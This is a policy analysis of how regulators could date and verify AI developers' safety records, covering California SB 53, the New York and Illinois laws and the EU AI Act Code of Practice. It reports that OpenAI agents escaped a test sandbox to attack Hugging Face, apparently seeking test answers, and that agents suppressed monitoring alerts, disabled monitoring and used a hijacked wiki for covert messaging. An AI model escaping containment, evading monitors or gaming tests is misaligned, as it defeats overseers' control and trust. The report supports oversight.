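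Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, examined 39,888 grants dated from 1996 to 2005. For each one they compared the share's return over the 20 trading days after the stated date with its return over the 20 days before. With honest dates, the later return should be the lower of the two about half the time. Heron and Lie assumed that it would never be lower for a manipulated grant, because the company had picked a low point. If *q* is the share of grants with a lower return afterwards, the share of manipulated grants is

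$$p = 1 - 2q$$

If the return was lower afterwards for 38.5% of grants, for instance, the estimate would be 23%.

On 29 August 2002, the SEC began requiring executives to report grants within two business days. Before that, they often didn't have to report them until after the end of the financial year, which left months of past share prices to choose from. The table gives the estimates for grants with no regular annual date and an exercise price equal to the market price, because these offered the best chance to cheat.

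| Grants | Estimated share manipulated |
|---|---|
| Before the two-day rule | 23.0% |
| After the rule, all grants | 10.0% |
| After the rule, filed on time | 7.0% |
| After the rule, filed late | 19.9% |

Among grants that executives reported within one day, the estimate was only 0.3%. This strongly supports short deadlines, although the fall after 2002 may have had other causes. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which introduced the new rule, also raised penalties for corporate fraud, and Congress passed it after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals. The gap between punctual and late filings is partly mechanical, since a grant that a company backdates by a month will look a month late when it arrives.

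Executives filed 34% of their grants late in the last four months of 2002 and 13% late in 2005, despite the legal duty to file on time. The SEC could find these late filings by comparing the grant date with the filing date. Roughly one in five of them was suspect. An office that received safety records could likewise compare the date typed in each record with the date it arrived. Most late records might be innocent, but the office could check them first.

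### What clinical trial registers prevented

Medical researchers who choose what to measure after seeing the results can pick whatever makes the treatment look good, and AI safety teams have a similar problem. Since 2005, a group of leading medical journals has required researchers to register each trial publicly before the first patient joins. Many use ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government register that opened in 2000. Researchers write their own entries and can revise them at any time, but the site keeps every earlier version.

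Many researchers still registered late. Malički, Nachev and colleagues (2025), in *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, checked 1,091 trials, run at seven universities, that finished collecting their main data between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 698 of them (64%) on time. The share rose from 52% for trials that finished collecting this data in 2014 to 71% for those that finished in 2017. The study counted a trial as on time if it was registered by the end of the month it started, so these figures may include some late registrations.

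Registration did not always keep researchers to their plans. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues, 2009) examined 323 published trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology. For 147 of them, the researchers had registered a clear main outcome before the trial ended. In 46 of those (31%), the published outcome differed from the registered one. Mathieu and colleagues could judge the effect of the change in 23 cases, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result. Without the registers, nobody outside the research teams could have counted these changes.

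Some researchers changed their clinical trials' start dates after registering late. A trial counts as registered in advance if its start date is no earlier than its registration date. Researchers can't change the registration date, but they supply the start date themselves. *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered* (Holst and Carlisle, 2024) examined the version histories of 11,908 trials that entered ClinicalTrials.gov in 2015. In 235 of them (2.0%), the first version showed late registration, but the researchers later moved the start date so that the trial appeared to have been registered in advance. In 158 of these cases, they made the change after the trial had finished.

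Holst and Carlisle could not tell whether anyone had meant to deceive, and some changes may have corrected honest mistakes. But none of the articles published for 113 of the trials mentioned the change, and 12 explicitly claimed that the trial was registered in advance. An AI developer would have a similar opportunity to change the discovery date of an incident, which it also supplies itself.

The old start dates were always public, but hardly anyone would have noticed the changes from the current entries. The trials averaged 6.5 versions each, and one had 180. Holst and Carlisle had to use purpose-built software to retrieve them. A public body that keeps old versions of safety records should therefore make changes to important dates easy to search for.

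Someone also has to act on what the dates show. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) examined trials that the journal's editors had flagged as possibly registered late. The journal asked 72 authors whose trials were registered late whether they had registered in advance, and 60 said yes, even though a public register could prove them wrong. That rate doesn't apply to authors in general, because it covers only late-registered trials. These authors were also answering a journal rather than an official, so they risked rejection more than prosecution.

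Most rejected trials were still published. Of 176 trials submitted between 2019 and 2021 without proper advance registration, 155 later appeared in a journal, including 96 in journals that claimed to follow the registration rule. Only about a sixth disclosed the registration problem.

Reviewers who check registration dates can use them to screen out trials. *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment* describes how reviewers screened trials of COVID-19 treatments before relying on their results. They marked 39 trials for exclusion because they were registered late and another 12 because they were unregistered. They passed 109 trials, but for 25 of these the registration date alone did not show that the trial had been registered in time. The reviewers could pass those 25 only because the registers also kept the date each entry was first submitted.

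## Mandated filings with California, New York and Illinois

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required AI developers to send certain safety documents to Cal OES, the office that coordinates the state's response to emergencies. Because these filings are mandated, Cal OES doesn't have to attract customers, as BOIP and WIPO did for their document-dating services, and it can receive documents even from developers who would rather have no outside date for them. But it can count on receiving only what the law requires, and SB 53 requires fairly little.

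### What developers must send to Cal OES

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). It places extra duties on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

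Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has only 24 hours, but that warning goes to whichever authority is appropriate, which might be the police. The statute lists four things that the reporting system must cover:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
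- a short, plain description
- whether the incident was associated with the developer's internal use of a model

The list leaves out the date the developer discovered the incident, although the 15-day deadline runs from that date. If a report arrives on 10 October about an incident on 1 August, Cal OES can see that 70 days have passed, but it can't tell whether the report is late, because the developer may have discovered the incident on 30 September. The SEC could spot late reports of stock options because its deadline ran from the grant date, which was on the form. Cal OES could probably add a discovery date to its form, since the four items look like a minimum. The developer would still supply that date, but it would have to commit to one before anyone started asking questions.

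Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, such as engineers using an unreleased model to write the company's code. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates to Cal OES in writing, though the statute doesn't define "reasonable".

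Developers may eventually be able to send their incident reports somewhere other than Cal OES. SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then comply with that instead. The federal rules don't have to require any report to California, so Cal OES might hold only the developer's declaration that it had chosen the federal route. A federal body would then have to act as the witness.

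### The portal and the power to check

Developers file through a secure website. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the public page for the portal, says developers and members of the public can use the portal to submit incident reports and risk summaries confidentially. Neither that page nor the statute mentions a dated receipt. The portal may well send an automatic acknowledgement, and its software presumably records when each file arrives. But a developer that wants to prove the arrival time years later would need stronger evidence, such as a signed receipt containing the file's hash. Cal OES could buy RFC 3161 timestamps for this, much as BOIP does.

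Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers send, and it may review those from the public. SB 53 doesn't require it to review the risk summaries, which it must restrict to staff with a specific need to see them. The statute also doesn't let Cal OES demand the test results behind a summary, inspect a developer's log or question its employees. Officials therefore can't check whether the tests took place, though they might find an obvious contradiction by comparing a summary with the developer's earlier summaries and public statements.

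Developers might not keep the underlying records. Under SB 53's only retention rule for developers, a developer that redacts a safety document it must publish has to keep the unredacted information for five years. The rule doesn't cover a test result that was never in one of those documents, so SB 53 doesn't stop the developer from deleting it right after sending Cal OES a summary.

The main deterrent is the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Private citizens can't sue under the Act for breaches of these duties. A false summary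 sent to Cal OES therefore carries more legal risk than the bare hash of a false record, because the summary makes a claim in words.

### What the law would do for the 3 March record

Suppose the company in the 3 March example, which released its model on 10 March, is a large frontier developer and sends its summaries on the last day of each quarter. If the test concerned only the risks of a public release, Cal OES would hold nothing about it. If the company had also used the model internally and the same test informed its assessment of that use, Cal OES would receive a summary on 31 March, three weeks after the release. An honest company would file a summary saying that staff had tested the model in early March and found it below the threshold. A company that invented the record on 20 March would file the same summary on the same day, so the filing couldn't help anyone tell the two apart.

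A summary is a new document with its own date. If Cal OES gives it a receipt, the receipt shows that the summary existed on 31 March. Its phrase "in early March" is a claim by the company, just like "3 March" typed at the top of the disputed record. The summary's hash doesn't date the test result either, because the company calculates it from the summary's text alone, and it would be the same whether the result was older than the summary, newer or made up.

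SB 53's requirement to publish transparency reports is more useful here, though the reports don't have to go to Cal OES. A developer must publish a report on its website before or when it releases a new frontier model. A large frontier developer's report must summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments of the model and their results. So on 10 March the company would have had to tell the public what its assessment had found. If it hadn't carried one out by then, it would have had to leave out the result or invent one. If it had forgotten the test and tried to cover this up on 20 March, it would have to explain why its 10 March report didn't mention the test.

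The company controls its website and could edit the page later. Cal OES could address this by saving a copy of each transparency report on the day it appears. It probably wouldn't need new powers, since the reports are public. A journalist or a web archive could also save copies, but neither has a duty to check the site on the day a report is published.

A saved report would still be only a summary. It would show that the company had claimed a satisfactory result by 10 March, but it wouldn't link that claim to the particular record the company produced in September.

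### Adding a checkpoint to each filing

The company could make that link by including its newest checkpoint in each filing. A checkpoint is a few lines of text, so it would fit in a web form. Cal OES would only have to keep it and record when it arrived. An investigator who obtained the company's log could then confirm that the test results behind a summary existed by the filing date.

This would often fail with quarterly filings, because the 31 March checkpoint would also cover a record the company invented on 20 March. The previous checkpoint would date from 31 December, so the company could rewrite 79 days of its log without contradicting the state's files. The timing of the checkpoint therefore matters more than the number of documents filed with it.

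| When the company lodges checkpoints | Last checkpoint before 20 March | Would it expose a record invented on 20 March? |
|---|---|---|
| With its quarterly summaries | 31 December | No |
| With its summaries and each transparency report | 10 March | Yes |
| Every night | 19 March | Yes |

A checkpoint in the transparency report would fall on the date that matters in this dispute. The company could still invent a record on 9 March and date it 3 March, and only nightly checkpoints would reveal the false date. But backdating by a few days before a release does less harm, because the company had at least reached a judgement while it could still hold the model back.

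Any developer could start doing this voluntarily, and Cal OES could probably add an optional box to its form. Making checkpoints compulsory would probably require a new law, because SB 53 lets Cal OES make regulations only about designating federal rules.

Checkpoints would help less with incident reports, where the worry is that a developer will claim a later discovery date than the true one. They could help if developers also had to log each alert from their monitoring software as it came in. A company that claimed to have discovered an incident on 30 September would then have to explain an alert from 3 August. But finding that alert would require the log, which Cal OES has no power to demand.

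### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets, was the first prominent test of California's reporting rules. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment that was meant to be isolated. About 700 of its agents escaped and attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to a state complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents reached five customer datasets, and Hugging Face's investigation suggested that they were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

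California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The statute defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the break-in does not clearly fit any of them.

| Kind of incident that developers must report | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury | No reported death or injury |
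| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No sign of harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

On the fourth kind, KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that the law expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking skill, so someone could argue that the exclusion didn't apply. They would still have to show that the agents had used deception against OpenAI and that this revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

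The developer is the first to decide whether to report an incident, and it does so in private. SB 53 doesn't require a company to tell anyone that it considered reporting one and chose not to. Requiring companies to log that decision, with reasons, and cover it with a checkpoint would help an investigator see what the company knew at the time and judge whether the decision was reasonable.

The missing filing mattered little here, because Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion itself and both companies disclosed it publicly. Incidents with no outside victim to notice them are more worrying. On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its safety practices. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both counts are right,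 more than 50 incidents were undisclosed.

These figures come from a party to the lawsuit, although the larger one comes from OpenAI's own answers. The two counts may also be based on different definitions of losing control of an agent. An OpenAI spokesman told NPR, in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He also said that OpenAI had cooperated constructively with the Attorney General, while the state accused the company of stonewalling the investigation.

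Bonta's office obtained this information through its own investigation. On 30 September it subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about the security of its models, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. California's Attorney General can therefore already demand the underlying records, but his office is separate from Cal OES and generally acts after something has gone wrong. A company also answers a subpoena with whatever version of the log exists that day. If Cal OES held earlier checkpoints, the Attorney General could test whether the company had changed the log before handing it over.

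The lawsuit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms the community at large. The Unfair Competition Law's penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million. The state's choice makes sense if most of what OpenAI did fell outside SB 53's reporting duties.

According to the Associated Press, Bonta noted in the complaint that in October OpenAI had reported finding that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did that, a developer might truthfully report discovering an incident months after it happened, and its log of alerts would show nothing unusual in the meantime. An agent that deceives its developer to switch off monitoring also comes closer to the fourth kind of reportable incident than the Hugging Face attack did. Outsiders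 can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report about the October finding, because filings to Cal OES are confidential. Cal OES must publish anonymised totals each year, starting on 1 January 2027.

The Hugging Face case shows that an empty file at Cal OES means very little, though not that mandated filings are useless. The office can't tell whether nothing happened, an incident fell below the reporting threshold, or a developer broke the law by not reporting. Mission Local, which published Pho's article, reported that SB 53 also failed to cover several later cases in which models from Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems. Much of what the public knows about the recent attacks came from outside researchers, who could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access.

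### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2025 that she had signed it. She said it would require developers to report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred, and would create an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, to oversee developers.

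New York's deadline is a fifth as long as California's, but it may start later, because it runs from "determining" that an incident occurred rather than "discovering" it. A company might discover odd behaviour on 1 August and determine three weeks later that it was an incident. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its delay over the Medicare breach. A developer that reads "determining" this way could take longer to report in New York than in California and still claim to be on time.

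The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep the dates of every revision to their safety protocols. They would also have had to keep enough detail about each test for an outsider to repeat it, for as long as the model was in use and five years after that. Hochul then negotiated changes that replaced much of the bill with language modelled on SB 53. The original rule would have made it harder for a developer to claim that it had lost a test record, but the developer could still have rewritten the record because it would have held the only copy.

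Illinois's SB 315 was the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). California's SB 53 has no such requirement. An auditor can ask for the raw results and compare them with the summary, which Cal OES can't do.

An audit doesn't necessarily establish when a record was made, however. An auditor who examines a 3 March record in December has to rely on evidence the company controls. Checkpoints on file with a state office would let the auditor confirm that the log is the original. An auditor who was present on 3 March, or who received the test result that evening, could act as a witness without a checkpoint.

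The same company will often have to file in all three states, since each law concerns the largest developers. This overlap provides a modest check on the company's records. If a company gave California one discovery date for an incident and New York another, officials who compared the two reports would notice. If the states began to collect checkpoints, officials could also compare those to detect a split view.

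### Proposals for stronger reporting

In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said that California's SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", as quoted in Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to gather experts and recommend changes within two months. His order covered two of the gaps described above. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reported that the group would consider how to have independent organisations verify the safety documents that state law requires of developers, and how to widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control.

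The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a report on SB 53 on 10 November, before the group had finished. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents the law as a way to avoid regulating AI too early, which may lock in rules that don't work, or too late, which may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 makes companies disclose evidence that lawmakers can then use to write better rules. The report says that California will need to build up its capacity for evaluation and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

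Singer and colleagues describe the approach as trusting companies to manage their own risks while giving public bodies the power to verify what they claim. The text of SB 53 supports the first half of that description better than the second, because Cal OES can read what a developer sends but can verify very little of it. Several contributors to the analysis have since changed jobs, and their new employers include Cal OES, which receives the filings, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which submit them. The think tank disclosed these moves, and they don't discredit the analysis, but readers should know about them.

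California's own recommendations came out a week later, in a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts, and Newsom presented it on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The best-known proposal would let officials order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. Several others would change what the state knows about developers' records, and when. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the report recommends that California should:

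- expand the reporting of incidents and cut the deadline for critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours
- license independent auditors, and consider having officials assign them to companies
- extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees

Backdating of stock options fell after the SEC's two-day rule, which is some evidence for the 48-hour deadline. But if California's 48 hours ran from discovery, as its 15 days do now, a developer could still report on time by choosing a late discovery date. A shorter deadline would increase the temptation to do so, since an honest company would have less time to investigate before filing.

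A 48-hour deadline can force companies to report before they understand what happened. Some early reports will be wrong, as OpenAI's first account of the Medicare breach was. These errors are tolerable if officials treat an early report as a dated statement of what the company believed at the time. SB 53 already allows amended reports and protects reasonable statements made in good faith. Cal OES would need to keep the original report alongside each amendment. If officials punished honest mistakes, lawyers would soon learn to put almost nothing in first reports.

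Licensed auditors would make a bigger difference. They would test models throughout training, development and deployment and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu. In the 3 March example, an auditor might have sent the state its own findings on the model before the 10 March release. The company couldn't control the date of those findings, and the auditor would have seen the evidence behind them. The state would then hold something close to an endorsement, made by the auditor rather than the state.

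The value of this depends on the auditor's independence. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. An auditor in that position might agree to wait a few days before recording an awkward result. Having officials choose the auditor would reduce the pressure. In September, Newsom signed two laws that set standards for AI auditors, but neither requires an audit (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*).

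The proposal on whistleblowers matters for dates too. It would protect the former employee who makes the accusation in the 3 March example. Sometimes only witnesses inside a company know that a test took place and nobody logged it, which a hash cannot reveal.

Jefferson Public Radio's list of the recommendations doesn't include hashes, checkpoints or dated receipts. Legislators could still add them with little extra work, because a new law would have to rewrite the reporting rules anyway. The law could require a checkpoint with every incident report and transparency report, a discovery date on every incident report, and a signed receipt from the portal. These additions would show when a developer made its claims, so the auditors could concentrate on whether the claims were true.

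The November proposals that Newsom presented need the legislature's approval to become law, and lawmakers could introduce bills from 7 December. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly with lawmakers to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic welcomed the report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation. Until a bill passes, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, and an attack like the one on Hugging Face falls below the threshold the state applied in 2026.

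## Mandated filings with the EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office can learn much more about a model than Cal OES can, and sooner. Many leading developers have promised to give the office a full report on each of their most advanced models by the day the model goes on the EU market. But that promise is voluntary, and the law behind it sets few deadlines.

### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

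The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold for frontier developers.

Providers must notify the Commission when they know that they are developing a model with systemic risk. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, they must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The Act requires incident reports "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. The Commission can request a provider's test results, but the Act sets no date for submitting them without a request.

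The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The Code's safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Presumably, failing to follow it is not conclusive evidence of a violation either, so a signatory that files a report a day late has not necessarily broken the law.

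### What signatories send, and when

| Filing | Main contents | When the AI Office should have access |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Risk thresholds, the safeguards planned for each, and the points in development that trigger extra tests | Within five business days of the provider confirming it |
| Model Report | Test results, safeguards and the reasons for going ahead | By the time the model goes on the market |
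| Updated framework or Model Report | The new text, plus a log of changes with a version number and date | Within five business days of the provider confirming the update |
| First report of a serious incident | What happened, the harm and the provider's response | Two to 15 days after the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement |

A provider confirms a document by obtaining the internal approvals its own rules require. It must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. Because the provider controls the date of confirmation, it also controls when the five business days begin.

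Signatories must also assess their framework at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think it is failing. The assessment must record any time they did not follow the framework, and why. But the Code gives the AI Office access only to the framework and its updates, so signatories do not have to share their records of these lapses with the Office.

The Model Report is the most detailed filing. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, shows how much a provider must include:

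- a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, with the safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would fail
- an account of how the provider decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision
- all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with the methods and scoring
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks
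- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers

The provider can't redact the AI Office's version unless national security law requires it to. The report can be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the provider is acting in good faith. In that case the provider must send an interim report "without delay" with its reasons for going ahead and any material changes in the wider risks, but not the test results.

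A provider must update the report when it has reason to think the report's justification no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident or a jump in the model's abilities. It must finish the update before releasing a deliberate change to a model that is on the market. It must also file an update on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or meets the Code's test for being as safe as a known safe model.

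### Incident deadlines and retention periods

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. Except in exceptional circumstances, signatories have:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations

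A provider must also report an incident if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was involved. It must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. The provider must note in the report anything it doesn't yet know, which leaves a dated record of what it believed and didn't know early on.

The Code has the same gap as SB 53. A report must give the start and end dates of the incident, or the best approximations, but need not say when the provider became aware of its model's involvement, which is when the deadline starts.

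Signatories must keep incident documentation for at least five years after writing it or after the incident, whichever is later. They must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety measures for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

The Code's rules for internal decisions are looser. Signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments, but they don't have to store this information in one place and "may compile it" when the AI Office asks. The 10-year period doesn't clearly apply to this information. The record of 3 March contains both a test result and a staff member's judgement. The company would have to describe the result in a document that it keeps for 10 years, but it could compile its account of the judgement in September, after the accusation.

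### The 3 March record under the Code

Suppose the company in the 3 March example has signed the Code and releases its model in the EU on 10 March. It would have to confirm its framework by 24 February, and the AI Office should have access to it five business days later, on 3 March. The disputed record states that the model was below a threshold in that framework, so the AI Office would know the threshold. If the company later raised the threshold to make a bad result look acceptable, the new framework would differ from the version the AI Office had access to.

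The Model Report is due by 10 March. As with California's transparency report, a company that fabricated the record on 20 March would have to explain why the report left out the test. A company that fabricated the result before the release would also have to fabricate a method, scores and sample outputs, and the AI Office could ask for more samples or test the model itself.

The detail matters because a later forgery has to match it. If the threshold is a score of 50%, a summary that only places the model "below the threshold" is consistent with a record showing 12% or 49%. If the Model Report instead gives a score of 31% on 200 tasks, explains the scoring and includes five transcripts, a record produced in September has to agree with all of this, even if the company filed false results in March.

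This protection depends on the AI Office having a copy. Under the Code, a provider can give access through a public link to a page that might be on the provider's own server. In that case, the AI Office would need to download the report on 10 March and record the time. It could instead use its power to specify a secure channel for these reports, and have that channel issue a receipt with the file's hash.

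The 15-business-day extension weakens the protection further. It would move the full report's deadline to 31 March, so a provider could include a result it invented on 20 March. The interim report would show that the provider had claimed the risk was acceptable and given reasons, but not which score it was relying on. The AI Office could close this gap by granting extensions only to providers that lodge a checkpoint of their safety log with the interim report.

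### Drafts, discarded tests and dissent

Even a Model Report filed on time shows only that its contents existed by 10 March. The Code doesn't require the report to include the date of each test. If the company adds that a test ran on 3 March, that date is still its own claim, and the AI Office couldn't tell from the report if the test had actually run on 9 March. Earlier drafts may show that someone softened a conclusion, but the AI Office receives only the version that the company approved.

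Discarded tests are harder to deal with. The company must report all *relevant* results, but it makes the first judgement about which results are relevant. Suppose it ran a test on 2 March, got a score above the threshold, decided that the software had been faulty, and ran the test again on 3 March. It might leave out the first result honestly, but a company that disliked the first result could give the same explanation. The framework helps a little because it lists the points in development at which the company will run extra tests. If a result is missing for one of those points, the AI Office can ask about it.

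The Model Report must explain how the company decided to release the model, but the list doesn't require it to name employees who disagreed. An employee can create a dated record of dissent by writing to the AI Office directly. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced a secure tool that lets people who work with AI providers report possible violations. A message sent through this tool would be better evidence of an objection than an email on the company's server.

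Outside evaluators can also supply evidence that the provider doesn't control. The Code lets a provider arrange for them to send details of their access directly to the AI Office when the Model Report is due. If they also sent their test results directly, the AI Office could compare them with the provider's account.

### Powers since August 2026

At first, the AI Office could only discuss these filings with providers, because the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. It can now demand documents and information, obtain access to models for evaluation and require measures to reduce risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn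 from the market.

These powers matter for dating records because the AI Office, unlike Cal OES, can ask for the evidence behind a summary. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a model provider risks a fine if it ignores a request or replies with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A Model Report that the provider filed under the Code without a request may not count as a reply. The Commission might still treat a false report as a breach of the provider's other duties. It could also formally request that the provider confirm the report's main claims, so that a false confirmation would itself risk a fine.

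The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for evaluations. The Commission can demand the same access that a provider's employees have, including to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations, and it can order the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Such an order could leave a gap in the provider's logs, so the AI Office would need a dated note of the order in case someone later mistakes the gap for tampering.

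The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. A case about an incident could therefore last longer than the five years that the Code requires the provider to keep its documents. If the AI Office had its own copies, it would not depend on the provider's archive.

### The first requests for information

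The AI Office first used its new powers in August, when it sent requests for information to AI companies, but published accounts disagree about the day. Mondaq's article gives 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. The later date can't be right for all of the requests, because Borak (2026) had already reported on them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Borak's article doesn't confirm the 24 August date, however.

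The European Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported. The Commission asked them how they protected their models, used outside evaluators and monitored models after release. It enclosed guidance on how outside evaluations should work. The other requests concerned copyright and training data.

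By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their models' attacks on other organisations. Officials said both companies did so before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Whether they met the Code's five-day deadline depends on when each company became aware of its model's involvement, and the companies supply those dates themselves.

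The law may not have required those reports. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European think tank cep, argues that the Act's incident-reporting duty covers only providers of marketed models. A Commission official took a broader view in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example. If a company contests that reading, the courts will have to decide whether some of the most important incident filings are mandatory.

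In a later case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages to each other. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but a spokesman would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The AI Office presumably knows the date the report arrived, and publishing only that date would let outsiders judge the delay without seeing the contents, which Article 78 of the Act protects.

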